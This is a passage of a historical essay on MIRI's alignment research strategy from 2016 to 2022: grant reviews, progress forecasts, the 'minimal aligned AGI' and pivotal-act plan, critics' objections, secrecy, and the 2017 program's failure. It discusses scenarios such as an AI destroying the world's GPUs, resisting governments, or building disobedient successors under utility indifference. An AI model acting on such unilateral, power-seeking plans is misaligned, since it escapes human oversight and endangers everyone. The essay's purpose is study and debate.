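Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce an account that applied to the AI people were likely to build. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone find or fix its problems. AIXI, which was close to what MIRI wanted, did not seem to have been useful for real systems, although two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired their work. He also thought any practical approximation to MIRI's theories might lose the properties that made the theories attractive.

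Soares answered that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas that researchers already used. He pointed instead to Bayesian probability and Pearl's work on causality, which had helped people design and understand AI systems without describing any of them completely. These examples show that basic theory can be useful in AI, but they don't show that MIRI's theory would be.

Dewey's second reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. He knew that a lack of support could be misleading, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But for decision theory he could rely on the judgment of a few philosophers who had examined it seriously, while the AI researchers who had examined MIRI's other work were mostly unconvinced.

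Dewey also thought a better alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of, an approach he took largely from Christiano. It suited existing AI research, and a system could check with people when it was unsure. He expected that if a lack of theory was dangerous, it would probably cause some failures that researchers could learn from while systems were still weak.

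He roughly estimated a 20 percent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if there was little other alignment research. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10 percent. He wouldn't go as low as 1 percent, because thoughtful people at MIRI disagreed with him. He thought a 10 percent chance of being very helpful was enough reason to continue some of the work, especially since other funders were likely to neglect it.

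In the discussion that followed, one commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. Another objection was that Open Philanthropy's four advisers might share a blind spot, since all of them had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment. The concern was reasonable, though Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach and knew it well. In 2020 Issa Rice summarised the debate in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* and still found it unclear what the two sides disagreed about.

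### A larger grant after one good review

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). It said the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

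The review was good evidence that logical induction was a serious achievement, and a reason to distrust the low marks for the papers that led to it. It was weaker evidence that anyone would use the theory to make AI safe. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical, and Open Philanthropy justified the grant by saying that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

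### MIRI's forecasts of its own progress

MIRI also forecast how much progress it would make in each research area. Soares made the predictions for 2015 to 2017, and he and Garrabrant scored the results. Garrabrant then took over the forecasting for 2018. On their scale, 1 means "limited" progress, 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable". MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives these figures:

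| Area | 2015: predicted / scored | 2016: predicted / scored | 2017: predicted / scored | 2018: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 |

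MIRI was slightly too pessimistic overall. Its predictions for the three years averaged 2.4, and its scores averaged about 2.7. Eight of the 15 predictions were exactly right, but five were wrong by two points or more. Soares expected too little progress on Vingean reflection and too much on error tolerance.

Progress was also uneven. Error tolerance and value specification, the areas most directly concerned with getting an AI to accept correction and want the right things, never scored above 2. The high scores were for theories of how an agent should reason. This pattern is easy to miss in Garrabrant's new 2018 categories, which grouped Vingean reflection, error tolerance and most of value specification as "robust delegation". That category scored 3, 4 and 4, the same as Vingean reflection alone, because MIRI based each score mainly on the year's most important results. MIRI warned that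 the new categories made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they were.

### Could anyone have foreseen the verdicts?

These grades have almost no bearing on the 2020 verdict. The 2016 reviewers finished before the 2017 program began. MIRI's scores left out research it did not expect to publish soon, so even someone who had read every forecast could not have known how the unpublished program was going.

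The decision to end Agent Foundations in 2024 was easier to anticipate. MIRI's leaders thought AI was advancing too fast for the theory to be ready in time, and the advisers had raised a similar danger eight years earlier when they considered what would happen if deep learning succeeded within 20 years. One commenter on Dewey's essay wrote that theory was behind practice and that the gap would probably grow. But the advisers had not predicted when AGI would arrive, and Soares had never assumed that developers would use MIRI's theory by default. He was betting that basic research could change the direction of the field. The sceptics were right that this was a long shot, but a bet that someone gives a 10 percent chance can still be worth making.

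MIRI's scores measured how much its researchers had learned in a year, not how much was left to learn, so they could not have shown whether the research was on course to succeed. Decision theory scored a 3 every year, and it would have scored the same whether a full solution needed five more such years or five hundred. Yudkowsky's email gave a better idea of how much work remained. It described three steps for the shutdown problem, of which MIRI had taken only the first as of 2016: recognise that utility indifference was an open problem, solve it for an agent with unlimited computing power, and "much later" make it work with real machine learning.

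## 2017 to 2022: the plan for a minimal aligned AGI and how it fell apart

At the end of 2017, while raising money to hire more staff, MIRI explained how its research could help to bring about a good future. It started from the outcome it wanted and asked what would most likely bring that about. It then asked the same question about the answer, and kept going until it reached something people could already work on:

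1. Humanity eventually works out what a good long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. It first needs a stable period in which to think, because people who settle such questions in a hurry are likely to make catastrophic mistakes.
3. The stable period can begin only after the "acute risk period", when AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Ending the acute risk period takes some powerful new technology.
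5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. This should be a minimal aligned AGI, because MIRI expected every extra capability to make alignment substantially harder.
7. Its developers need a large enough lead over their competitors to spend time on safety. They also need to know which part of the system solves which problem, and how the parts interact.
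8. They can understand a system that well only if leading researchers steer early towards designs that are easy to understand and align.

MIRI's research was about the eighth step. MIRI expected that developers could not align most kinds of AGI after building it without delays of several years, so the field had to choose a suitable kind in advance. It hoped that theory would help identify one, and it planned to share what it learned with leading developers. MIRI called this the most likely route to success but thought others were worth some effort too. Each step depends on the ones after it, so a failure at the eighth would undermine all the rest.

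### What counts as a pivotal act

The action that ends the acute risk period is a pivotal act. The article *Pivotal act* on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. A red ace stands for a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace for one that turns out badly. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal, because the situation would be much the same.

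By this standard, curing cancer is not a pivotal act, but speeding up alignment research could be. Suppose an AI could scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would then have 10,000 years to think about alignment for every year that passed outside. They might still fail, but their chances would be much better than those of fifty people racing against everyone else.

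The definition is strict because almost any project can claim some connection to saving the world. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that can only prove theorems people have chosen beforehand. It might be very safe, and mathematics is useful for alignment, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would end the danger. The hard part of building a limited AI is finding a pivotal act where restricting the AI to that act makes it much safer to build.

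### The least dangerous thinking

As Rob Bensinger later had to explain, the word "minimal" limits the AGI's capabilities and not the work that goes into aligning it.

Arbital's *Minimality principle*, which Yudkowsky last edited in October 2017, gives the underlying idea that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later ones from destroying the world. The least dangerous plan is the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the one with the fewest risky-looking physical actions. For example, a plan in which the AI only talks to people might look gentle, but it could require an AI that is very good at predicting and influencing human minds. The principle also applies to how the AI searches for solutions. Most searches might stay within one field, such as chemistry. The AI would need permission to search every field at once, and people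 would check the results before it continued.

In Yudkowsky's strawberry task, developers ask an AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, but not the molecular level, and put them on a plate. Nobody knows how to do this, so the AI would have to invent biotechnology well beyond anything people have, and do the task without causing a disaster. Bensinger thought that aligning an AI for this task was similar, in difficulty and in kind, to aligning one for a pivotal act.

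The alternative is to entrust an AI with all human values. Yudkowsky's version of this is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. MIRI's earlier plans were closer to this, and according to one later recollection, MIRI switched to the limited kind of AI around 2016. CEV remained the long-term hope, but MIRI's 2017 plan was to put it off until the stable period.

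Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, doubted that the limited task was really easier. The strawberry request contains an unstated condition that the AI should cause no undesirable side effects, and specifying which ones are undesirable takes a lot of information about human values. But "what this agent wants" may have a fairly short mathematical definition. In her proposal, the AI would treat people as programs that were already running before anyone switched it on, and would infer their goals from those programs. The AI therefore could not change the goals by harming or manipulating people afterwards.

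Yudkowsky replied that people's preferences about situations far outside their experience would be much harder to train into a dangerously intelligent system than corrigibility. Bensinger accepted that the limited task might be harder in principle, but he did not believe that anyone could get CEV running within the few months or years before a competitor built a dangerous AGI. His argument is strong if that deadline is real, but it gives no reason to think that the limited task is feasible either. Bensinger suggested an AI that thinks only about one small volume of space, and never about its operators or itself, but he did not know what research would let anyone control what an AI thinks about.

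### Which links gave way

The foundations in step 8 failed first, when MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 program. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares thought the research was producing results, but too slowly given how soon they expected AGI, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. Without better foundations, developers also had no obvious way to reach the detailed understanding in step 7.

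One possible way out was to find an easier pivotal act, so that a weaker and less well understood AI would be enough. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay that Yudkowsky first published in June 2022, argues that no such act exists. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
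2. An AI that is safe only because it is weak does nothing to stop them. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also very safe.
3. If people could stop the other developers by themselves, they could do it now without waiting for AI.
4. The AI must therefore do something that people could not work out how to do, and an AI that capable is dangerous unless someone has aligned it.
5. Nobody can let it practise the real act thousands of times. Its good behaviour has to carry over from safe training tasks to a dangerous one that it has never done before.

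Yudkowsky's rough measure of the power required is an AI that could destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and that the example slightly overestimates what is needed. He sets a low standard for success, describing the whole challenge in *AGI Ruin* as getting a significant chance that anyone survives.

The third step in this argument is the weakest. An AI that could not stop the other developers by itself might still help people detect secret projects, persuade governments or do alignment research, and these improvements could add up. Yudkowsky thinks they would come too late or achieve too little, which is a judgement about politics and the speed of AI progress as much as about alignment. The 2017 plan also called for a powerful act by an AI that its developers understood well, not a weak act. Yudkowsky's argument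 therefore ruled out a fallback that mattered only because foundational research had not produced the understanding the plan required.

Step 7 required a suitable project, and there had never been one. In November 2017 Yudkowsky listed his conditions in a document that he published in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He graded each condition on a scale and described what he would consider adequate:

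| Condition | What "adequate" meant |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep results inside the project, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Security | No major government could steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | The leaders adopt something like CEV as a long-run goal, and in the short run put avoiding harm to humanity first |
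| Alignment mindset | The technical leader has shown an ability to invent new, deep safety measures and has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

The plan required secrecy and security because Yudkowsky expected that, in the last stage, the developers would spend at least a year with an AGI they could not yet align well enough for a pivotal act. Anyone who stole the code during that time could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. Two projects also could not fix their weaknesses by merging, because a secretive team that joined an open one would become a closed group inside an open organisation.

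In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind came closest on resources and that OpenAI was doing better safety research, but that neither had made much progress on alignment mindset. He complained that "there is no good guy group in AGI". MIRI said much the same in its plan, though it saw ways for some projects to reach the standard.

Alignment mindset worried Yudkowsky more than any other condition, because people who lack it cannot easily recognise it in others. He wrote that a project at the time would essentially have to trust him or Soares, or possibly Paul Christiano. This makes the standard very hard for an outsider to use, because a funder or government could check a project's security and lead but would have to take Yudkowsky's word on alignment mindset, which he considered the hardest condition to meet.

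When someone asked in late 2022 what MIRI's current plan was, Bensinger answered that MIRI was still trying to make progress on alignment, but he said of an organisational plan for solving it, "we don't currently have one". He said MIRI would make sure that any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" got funding, and would put everything it had into an idea with a significant amount of hope. It knew of several ideas with a scrap of hope but none with a significant amount. Some of its researchers were still following their own lines of work. This was Bensinger's own understanding, not an official position, but it fits what MIRI's leaders had been writing for two years.

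He still recommended that the companies building AGI aim for whichever pivotal act an AGI would be easiest to align for. One reader objected that companies willing to build AGI had already shown too little judgement to be trusted with such an act.

### Objections to the plan

Even with good foundations, the plan might have been a bad one. Andrew Critch, another researcher concerned with existential risk, argued this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He focused on one kind of pivotal act, in which a developer uses its AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He thought that merely intending to do this causes harm long before anyone has an AGI. Other institutions will not trust a group that plans to sabotage them, and the group's own members will begin to distrust each other as it grows. Competitors will rush out of fear, and if the group does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure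 to act before someone can stop it.

Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that someone has to stop careless projects, but he denied that the first developer therefore has to do it alone. He argued that a company will probably have other surprising technology before it has an AGI, and that it can show this technology to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the field. He even supported developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI companies were not the ones planning to use them.

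John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had not banned it despite alarming demonstrations and many proposals, and the danger from a plague is much easier to understand than the danger from AI. He accepted that planning a unilateral act would cause problems, but thought it was still orders of magnitude more likely to work than getting the major governments to act together. Yudkowsky also told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, because that would be far easier. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment. There was still no ban on AI research, but governments had moved slightly closer to one.

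Another reader raised an objection that is harder to answer. If a company destroyed the world's AI chips, governments would regard it as an enemy and begin rebuilding the factories. To make the act last, the company's AI would have to hold off their armed forces or win them over, and the company might in effect have to become a world government. An AI able to do this safely might not be much easier to build than one with all of humanity's values. Wentworth suggested that an AI might use propaganda instead of force, or make machines that kept destroying chips and were hard to eradicate, but only as rough possibilities. If the objection is right, limiting the AI's task helps much less than MIRI had hoped.

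In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many smaller acts. This would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk. Yudkowsky doubted that one of Critch's examples, an "AI immune system", was any more politically acceptable than the acts Critch wanted to avoid.

Christiano rejected the idea of a single decisive act altogether. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's essay, listed other ways for aligned AI systems to reduce the danger. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. None of these has to be decisive on its own. He also pointed out that an AI powerful enough to enforce a limit on computers would be powerful enough to impose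 any other policy, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He agreed that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought it was much more likely than survival was by Yudkowsky's estimate.

Yudkowsky answers that no such gradual measure would stop the next developer from destroying the world six months later. He also doubts that people could check an AI's contributions to alignment research, whereas Christiano thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Much of the disagreement depends on how useful AI becomes before it is dangerous. If Christiano is right about that, developers may have years of help from systems too weak for a pivotal act, and the absence of a weak pivotal act matters much less. Kosoy took a position between them in *Critical review of Christiano's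 disagreements with Yudkowsky*. She preferred the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defence takes, but agreed with Yudkowsky that it would need an aligned AI with considerable capabilities.

Wei Dai's objection is older and applies first to MIRI's earlier plan to build a Friendly AI itself. In a talk first posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build one, and that "someone" meant his institute. By 2013 MIRI's mission statement committed it to building such an AI only "as necessary". Dai says he was arguing against the plan as early as 2004. In 2025 he argued again that it had been a bad strategy even given what people knew at the time, because a small team in a race would face safety problems it could not see. He had wanted to delay AI and use the time to increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, for example through embryo selection.

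A participant in the 2025 discussion replied that many people's overconfidence does not prove that experts can never know when a system is safe. Many amateurs wrongly believe their home-made codes are secure, yet careful cryptographers do build systems that are probably secure against certain kinds of attack. The comparison is fair, but cryptographers reach that confidence partly by publishing their methods and letting strangers try to break them. The project in MIRI's 2017 plan would have kept its methods secret, so it would have had to find almost all of its mistakes by itself.

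## 2017 to 2020: the unpublished program and the verdict on it

The secretive project in MIRI's plan never existed, but MIRI did much of its own research in similar secrecy. The 2017 program was its attempt to find the kind of AI design that the eighth step called for. MIRI published the program's general aims, the names of the people who started it, and its total spending in those years. It kept the designs, the code and nearly all the results private, and no former employee appears to have published a technical account of them.

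Benya Fallenstein began a forerunner of the program in about 2015. Soares later wrote that nobody knew at the time whether her intuitions would work out. He was considering other ways to attack the alignment problem that year, and these inspired at least one of the new directions.

### What a replacement for gradient descent would have to do

Engineers can use gradient descent to train a network to translate, play Go or classify images without knowing how to do the task themselves, because they only need a way to measure the network's error. For the same reason, they may not know how the trained network does the task, even when it does it very well.

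MIRI wanted a method that would work on a similarly wide range of tasks but would be transparent from the start. Soares did not require it to match gradient descent in computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. He suggested that success might look like interval arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so most calculations involve small rounding errors, which can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For example, if a number is between 1.9 and 2.1, interval arithmetic gives 1.37 and 1.45 as the bounds on its square root. This is no faster than ordinary arithmetic, and the only reason to use it is that the true answer is guaranteed to lie within the bounds.

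A transparent alternative to gradient descent would also have given people a guarantee that gradient descent lacks. Soares hoped to help answer whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper bound on the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser. With such a bound, developers might be able to tell whether a system contained an unintended second search with its own goal.

But the comparison makes the job look easier than it was. Anyone who writes an interval version of the square root already knows exactly what a square root is and can prove that the bounds are correct. MIRI's researchers first had to work out what they wanted to bound. Soares admitted that he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense if someone pressed him to explain "optimization" or "aiming".

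They also needed a method that somebody would use. A slow but transparent method helps only if the people who build the first AGI choose it over a fast and opaque one, and they are unlikely to if it is a million times slower. Soares seems to have had a limit like this in mind, because in 2020 he described the aim as "pragmatically-feasible" foundations.

### Transparent thinking, deeper experiments and Haskell

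The program's second theme was finding parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition. In the older style of AI, programmers wrote symbols and rules by hand, which made the system easy to read but hard to apply to a messy world. In a neural network, the thinking is spread over a huge number of small numerical steps that mean very little individually. MIRI wanted neither to return to handwritten rules nor to ignore the kind of processing that neural networks do. It gave no public example of a part of cognition it had made transparent.

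The third theme was experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that people had yet put into software. MIRI did not name these problems either, but Soares explained why he preferred them to the more common work of making existing systems more reliable. He thought that even if that work progressed greatly, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

All three themes involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, and tools for repeating those tests quickly. The researchers wrote much of this software in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory. In a typed language, the programmer declares what kind of data each function takes and returns, and a type checker rejects any program that breaks these declarations before it runs. In the most expressive systems, a type can specify that a list is in order or has exactly ten items,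 and checking the program then amounts to checking a proof. This suited researchers who wanted to know in advance why a system would behave well. Soares told applicants to expect clear feedback, such as whether their code had passed the type checker or they had found a proof.

That kind of feedback can confirm that a program does what its types require, but MIRI's researchers still had to judge for themselves whether the types described anything important about alignment.

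### Staff and spending

At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire about ten research staff over the next two years. Applicants did not need a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning, but Soares wanted people who could program as well as a high-end engineer at Google. The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer. MIRI let him work on his own project of developing programming languages that are both highly reliable and highly efficient, a goal Soares considered very ambitious. Kmett also contributed to MIRI's engineering projects and helped with recruiting.

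The following figures come from MIRI (2018), MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI (2019) and MIRI's end-of-year update (2024). The staff numbers for 2017 and 2018 are estimates based on how many people MIRI later reported adding.

| Year | MIRI's forecast of its spending | Actual spending | Research staff at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | $2.1 million | about 11 |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.75 million | about 14 |
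| 2019 | $4.8 million, without moving costs | about $6 million | 19 |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | $7.7 million | 20 in February; no figure for December |

Each year MIRI spent more than it had forecast, partly because donors gave more than it expected. In 2018 the extra money went mainly to recruitment and a new office. In 2020 MIRI overspent mainly because of the pandemic, during which it relocated many of its staff.

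MIRI therefore spent nearly $20 million over the four years. The 2017 program cost less, perhaps much less, because the money also paid for Agent Foundations, workshops, offices and administration. Not all 20 researchers worked on the program. Evan Hubinger, for example, joined in 2019 to continue his own research on how to stop trained systems from developing the wrong aims. MIRI did not report how many people worked on the new directions, so outsiders cannot calculate how much effort went into them.

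### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy partly because it feared that a theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might turn out like interval arithmetic, making AI safer without making it more capable, in which case MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Or they might turn out like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it can't sort pictures of cats on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares thought it was very difficult to predict which kind of insight a piece of research would lead to, so he preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time, before releasing anything.

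He noted that this danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to producing AGI, because MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence how people built more capable systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

Soares's other main reason for the new policy was to help researchers think freely. Several, including Soares, had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas because they had not yet considered whether those ideas might be dangerous. MIRI tried retreats and dedicated rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process, and researchers reported that they could think more freely there. Under the policy, they could have an idea, share it with colleagues, and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

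Soares also thought that publishing took a lot of time and did little good at this stage. He compared most of MIRI's current research to Faraday's journals, which other scientists could safely ignore until somebody condensed them into equations. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood the motives behind them, so he concluded that outsiders gained little from his explanations.

Overall, he expected the policy to make the research significantly faster. The evidence was mostly researchers' impressions of how well they worked in private. Progress was slower than MIRI had hoped in every year it reported on, but nobody knows how fast it would have been with more openness.

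### Which of the expected costs MIRI paid

Soares listed five drawbacks in advance and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, which it would try hard to offset. It would also do less to speed up other people's work, but he was not very worried about that. He thought MIRI would probably suffer the other three in full: getting less useful criticism, finding it harder to raise money, and putting up with the social and practical burdens of keeping secrets.

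MIRI mostly avoided the first problem, at least in numbers. It had added eight research staff by December 2019, with a ninth due in February, so it nearly reached its goal of ten. But it had to find other ways of getting to know people. In 2018 it ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists, each four and a half days long, and counted one full-time hire and four interns among that year's participants. It also spent about $170,000 on nine interns. Outsiders can't tell whether these methods identified suitable people as well as open collaboration would have.

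The effect on fundraising was more visible. MIRI raised $601,120 in its 2019 fundraiser, short of its $1 million goal and less than the $947,000 it raised in 2018 or the $2.5 million it raised in 2017. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists nondisclosure as one of eight possible reasons. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or could no longer judge whether its work deserved their money. Other possible reasons include a fall in the value of cryptocurrency, changes in American tax law, fewer offers to match donations, and chance, since a few large donors usually affect the total strongly. MIRI did not know how much each reason mattered, so nobody can say how much money nondisclosure cost it.

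Lack of money did not end the program. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It had so much support that it held no fundraiser that winter.

The loss of criticism may have been the most serious harm from not publishing, though it is also the hardest to measure. Outsiders could not find mistakes in designs they had never seen. But publication would not have guaranteed useful criticism. Max Harms published his formula for corrigibility, and as far as he knew, nobody noticed its disastrous flaw until he found it himself. If MIRI had published its code, a few mathematicians and programmers might have read it closely, or nobody might have.

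Secrecy also ended MIRI's forecasts of its own progress, a cost Soares had not listed. For 2018, Garrabrant had predicted an average of 2.4 across five areas of research, on the scale where 2 means "weak-to-modest" progress. The actual average was 1.6. MIRI said that more of the year's research had remained private than Garrabrant expected, and that the scores were not a good guide to overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would publish. Donors therefore lost their most regular measure of MIRI's research shortly before the program got into trouble.

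### From confidence to disappointment

In 2018 Soares was optimistic. New lines of research kept opening up, and strands that had looked unrelated turned out to be connected. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually offer a way to approach every basic problem in aligning an AI for limited tasks.

In May 2019, MIRI called the previous year's progress "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations. It also said the work was going significantly slower than it would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. It was eager to hire more people to speed up the work.

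By December 2019, Soares sounded less sure. MIRI quoted him as saying that progress had been slower than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused every week. He and his colleagues would get stuck on something, stare at it for hours, and then realise they had been thinking about it the wrong way. His only specific example was that three problems that had seemed unrelated might all need order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "comes before" and "is at least as large as".

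Soares hoped this would lead to exciting results on the main obstacles to alignment, and expected to see some "reasonably soon". But he had expected more exciting results by then, so he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions and improving his frameworks. MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

A year later, Soares judged that the program had largely failed. His earlier reports may still have been accurate and honest, since a researcher can become less confused every week and remain very far from a useful result. He had warned that several years might pass between large results in this kind of research, but such long gaps made it hard for anyone, including him, to tell whether slow progress was leading to a solution. MIRI usually responded to slow progress by hiring more people, which would help only if a shortage of people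 was the cause.

The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. In March 2020, MIRI moved many of its researchers out of Berkeley to live and work in small groups in the countryside. MIRI reported in the December announcement that these groups got feedback on their ideas faster, put more effort into experiments that could settle important questions, and changed direction more often as a result. The biggest change was the move away from the 2017 program.

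### What MIRI meant by "largely failed"

In the statement MIRI published, Soares said the project had failed in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope" in it to keep putting their main efforts into it. He did not mean that the researchers had proved their aim impossible, or even that they had all stopped working on it.

MIRI judged the program a failure partly because it believed there was a deadline. Soares argued that if research is going slowly enough, the field does better to give up on it and look for a project with a real chance of influencing how people build the first AGI. The verdict therefore depended on his estimate of how much time was left, as well as on the research itself. The same rate of progress might have been acceptable if he had been confident that AGI was a century away. He gave no date in the announcement, so readers cannot tell how much faster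 the program would have needed to go.

Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. They thought someone might rescue the projects, for example by correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. But attempting a rescue would take time away from finding a better plan. MIRI therefore divided the people who had worked on the program. Some left because the institute was moving away from the work that suited them best. Others stayed to try to rescue the 2017 research, and a third group moved on to different experiments.

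MIRI had not decided what would replace the program. It considered becoming a home for several approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying some of the 2017 ideas into another project. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while its leaders looked for more promising plans and wrote up their general views.

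### Three possible causes

Soares did not know why the program had failed. He named three possibilities: MIRI might have carried it out badly, the domain might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. If MIRI had carried it out badly, a better-run team could try the same ideas again. If the theory was flawed, people with a different theory might still find transparent foundations for AI. The failure would be a bad sign for everyone else who attempts something similar only if the domain was too difficult.

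The public record contains a little evidence for the first explanation. MIRI blamed some of the early delay on ordinary software problems, and it was training new staff while it worked out what to build. This could explain why the program was late, but it is a poor explanation for why two of the people whose ideas started it lost hope after more than three years. Many people at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, which counts slightly against the third explanation. But they were not neutral judges, because some of them had invented the theory.

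Outsiders cannot tell which of the three explanations is right. They can check how much money MIRI spent, whom it hired and what it told donors, but these have little to do with why the program failed. With corrigibility, anyone who can follow simple algebra can see why utility indifference leads an agent to build disobedient machines, and can look for a way to avoid it. The 2017 program left no comparable result for outsiders to study. Nobody outside MIRI knows whether its researchers ran into a definite obstacle, found that their methods worked only on tiny problems, or never got as far as a method they could test, so another team could easily repeat their mistakes.

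MIRI could have reduced this problem by publishing an account of the failure. By Soares's own earlier argument, its fear of speeding up AI was a weaker reason for secrecy by then. He had written that MIRI's ideas were less likely to affect AI capabilities if AGI was close, and he had now given up partly because he believed that time was short. But he still had some hope in the theory, so he may have thought it could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Writing a clear account would also have taken time away from the search for a new plan.

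The verdict is fairly credible despite the secrecy. MIRI had spent three years asking donors for money on the basis of this research, so it was more likely to exaggerate its progress than its failure. But this supports only the claim that the program disappointed MIRI's leaders, not any particular explanation of why.

### The push of "2020/2021"

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, called a "2020/2021" research push the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing. He did not name the push, but described it as an ambitious project that involved many people and tested a speculative idea with "a shot at being amazing".

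Apart from the dates, his description fits the 2017 program better than anything else MIRI is known to have done. The dates suggest a later project, since MIRI's leaders had turned away from the 2017 program by December 2020. But MIRI's 2024 strategy update, which calls that program "the research push we began in 2017", lists no new project on a similar scale in 2021 or 2022. According to its end-of-year update, MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in those two years, and its spending fell from a peak in 2020 to a low in 2022. It would be surprising if it had launched another large research project then.

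Sabien therefore probably meant the last and most expensive stage of the 2017 program, and dated it slightly too late. He may instead have meant a new project, since some of the staff moved on to new experiments at the end of 2020, and MIRI could have kept these out of its public reports, as it had the details of the old program. He also said that he spoke only for himself, not for Soares or Yudkowsky. If he did mean the 2017 program, he judged its results more harshly than they did. Soares had at least reported that he was becoming less confused, and he still hoped that someone might rescue part of the work.

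## 2021 to 2022: from one failed program to pessimism about every known approach

When MIRI gave up on the 2017 program, it began looking for other plans, but its leaders remained pessimistic about the alternatives. Yudkowsky explained his pessimism about the whole field in an online discussion in September 2021, and Soares explained his in July 2022 by going through other researchers' plans one by one.

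### Yudkowsky's view in 2021

In the discussion, which MIRI published that November, Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. One asked how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He first answered that he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only prepare for a "miracle", by which he meant that his picture of the problem would turn out to be wrong in some helpful way.

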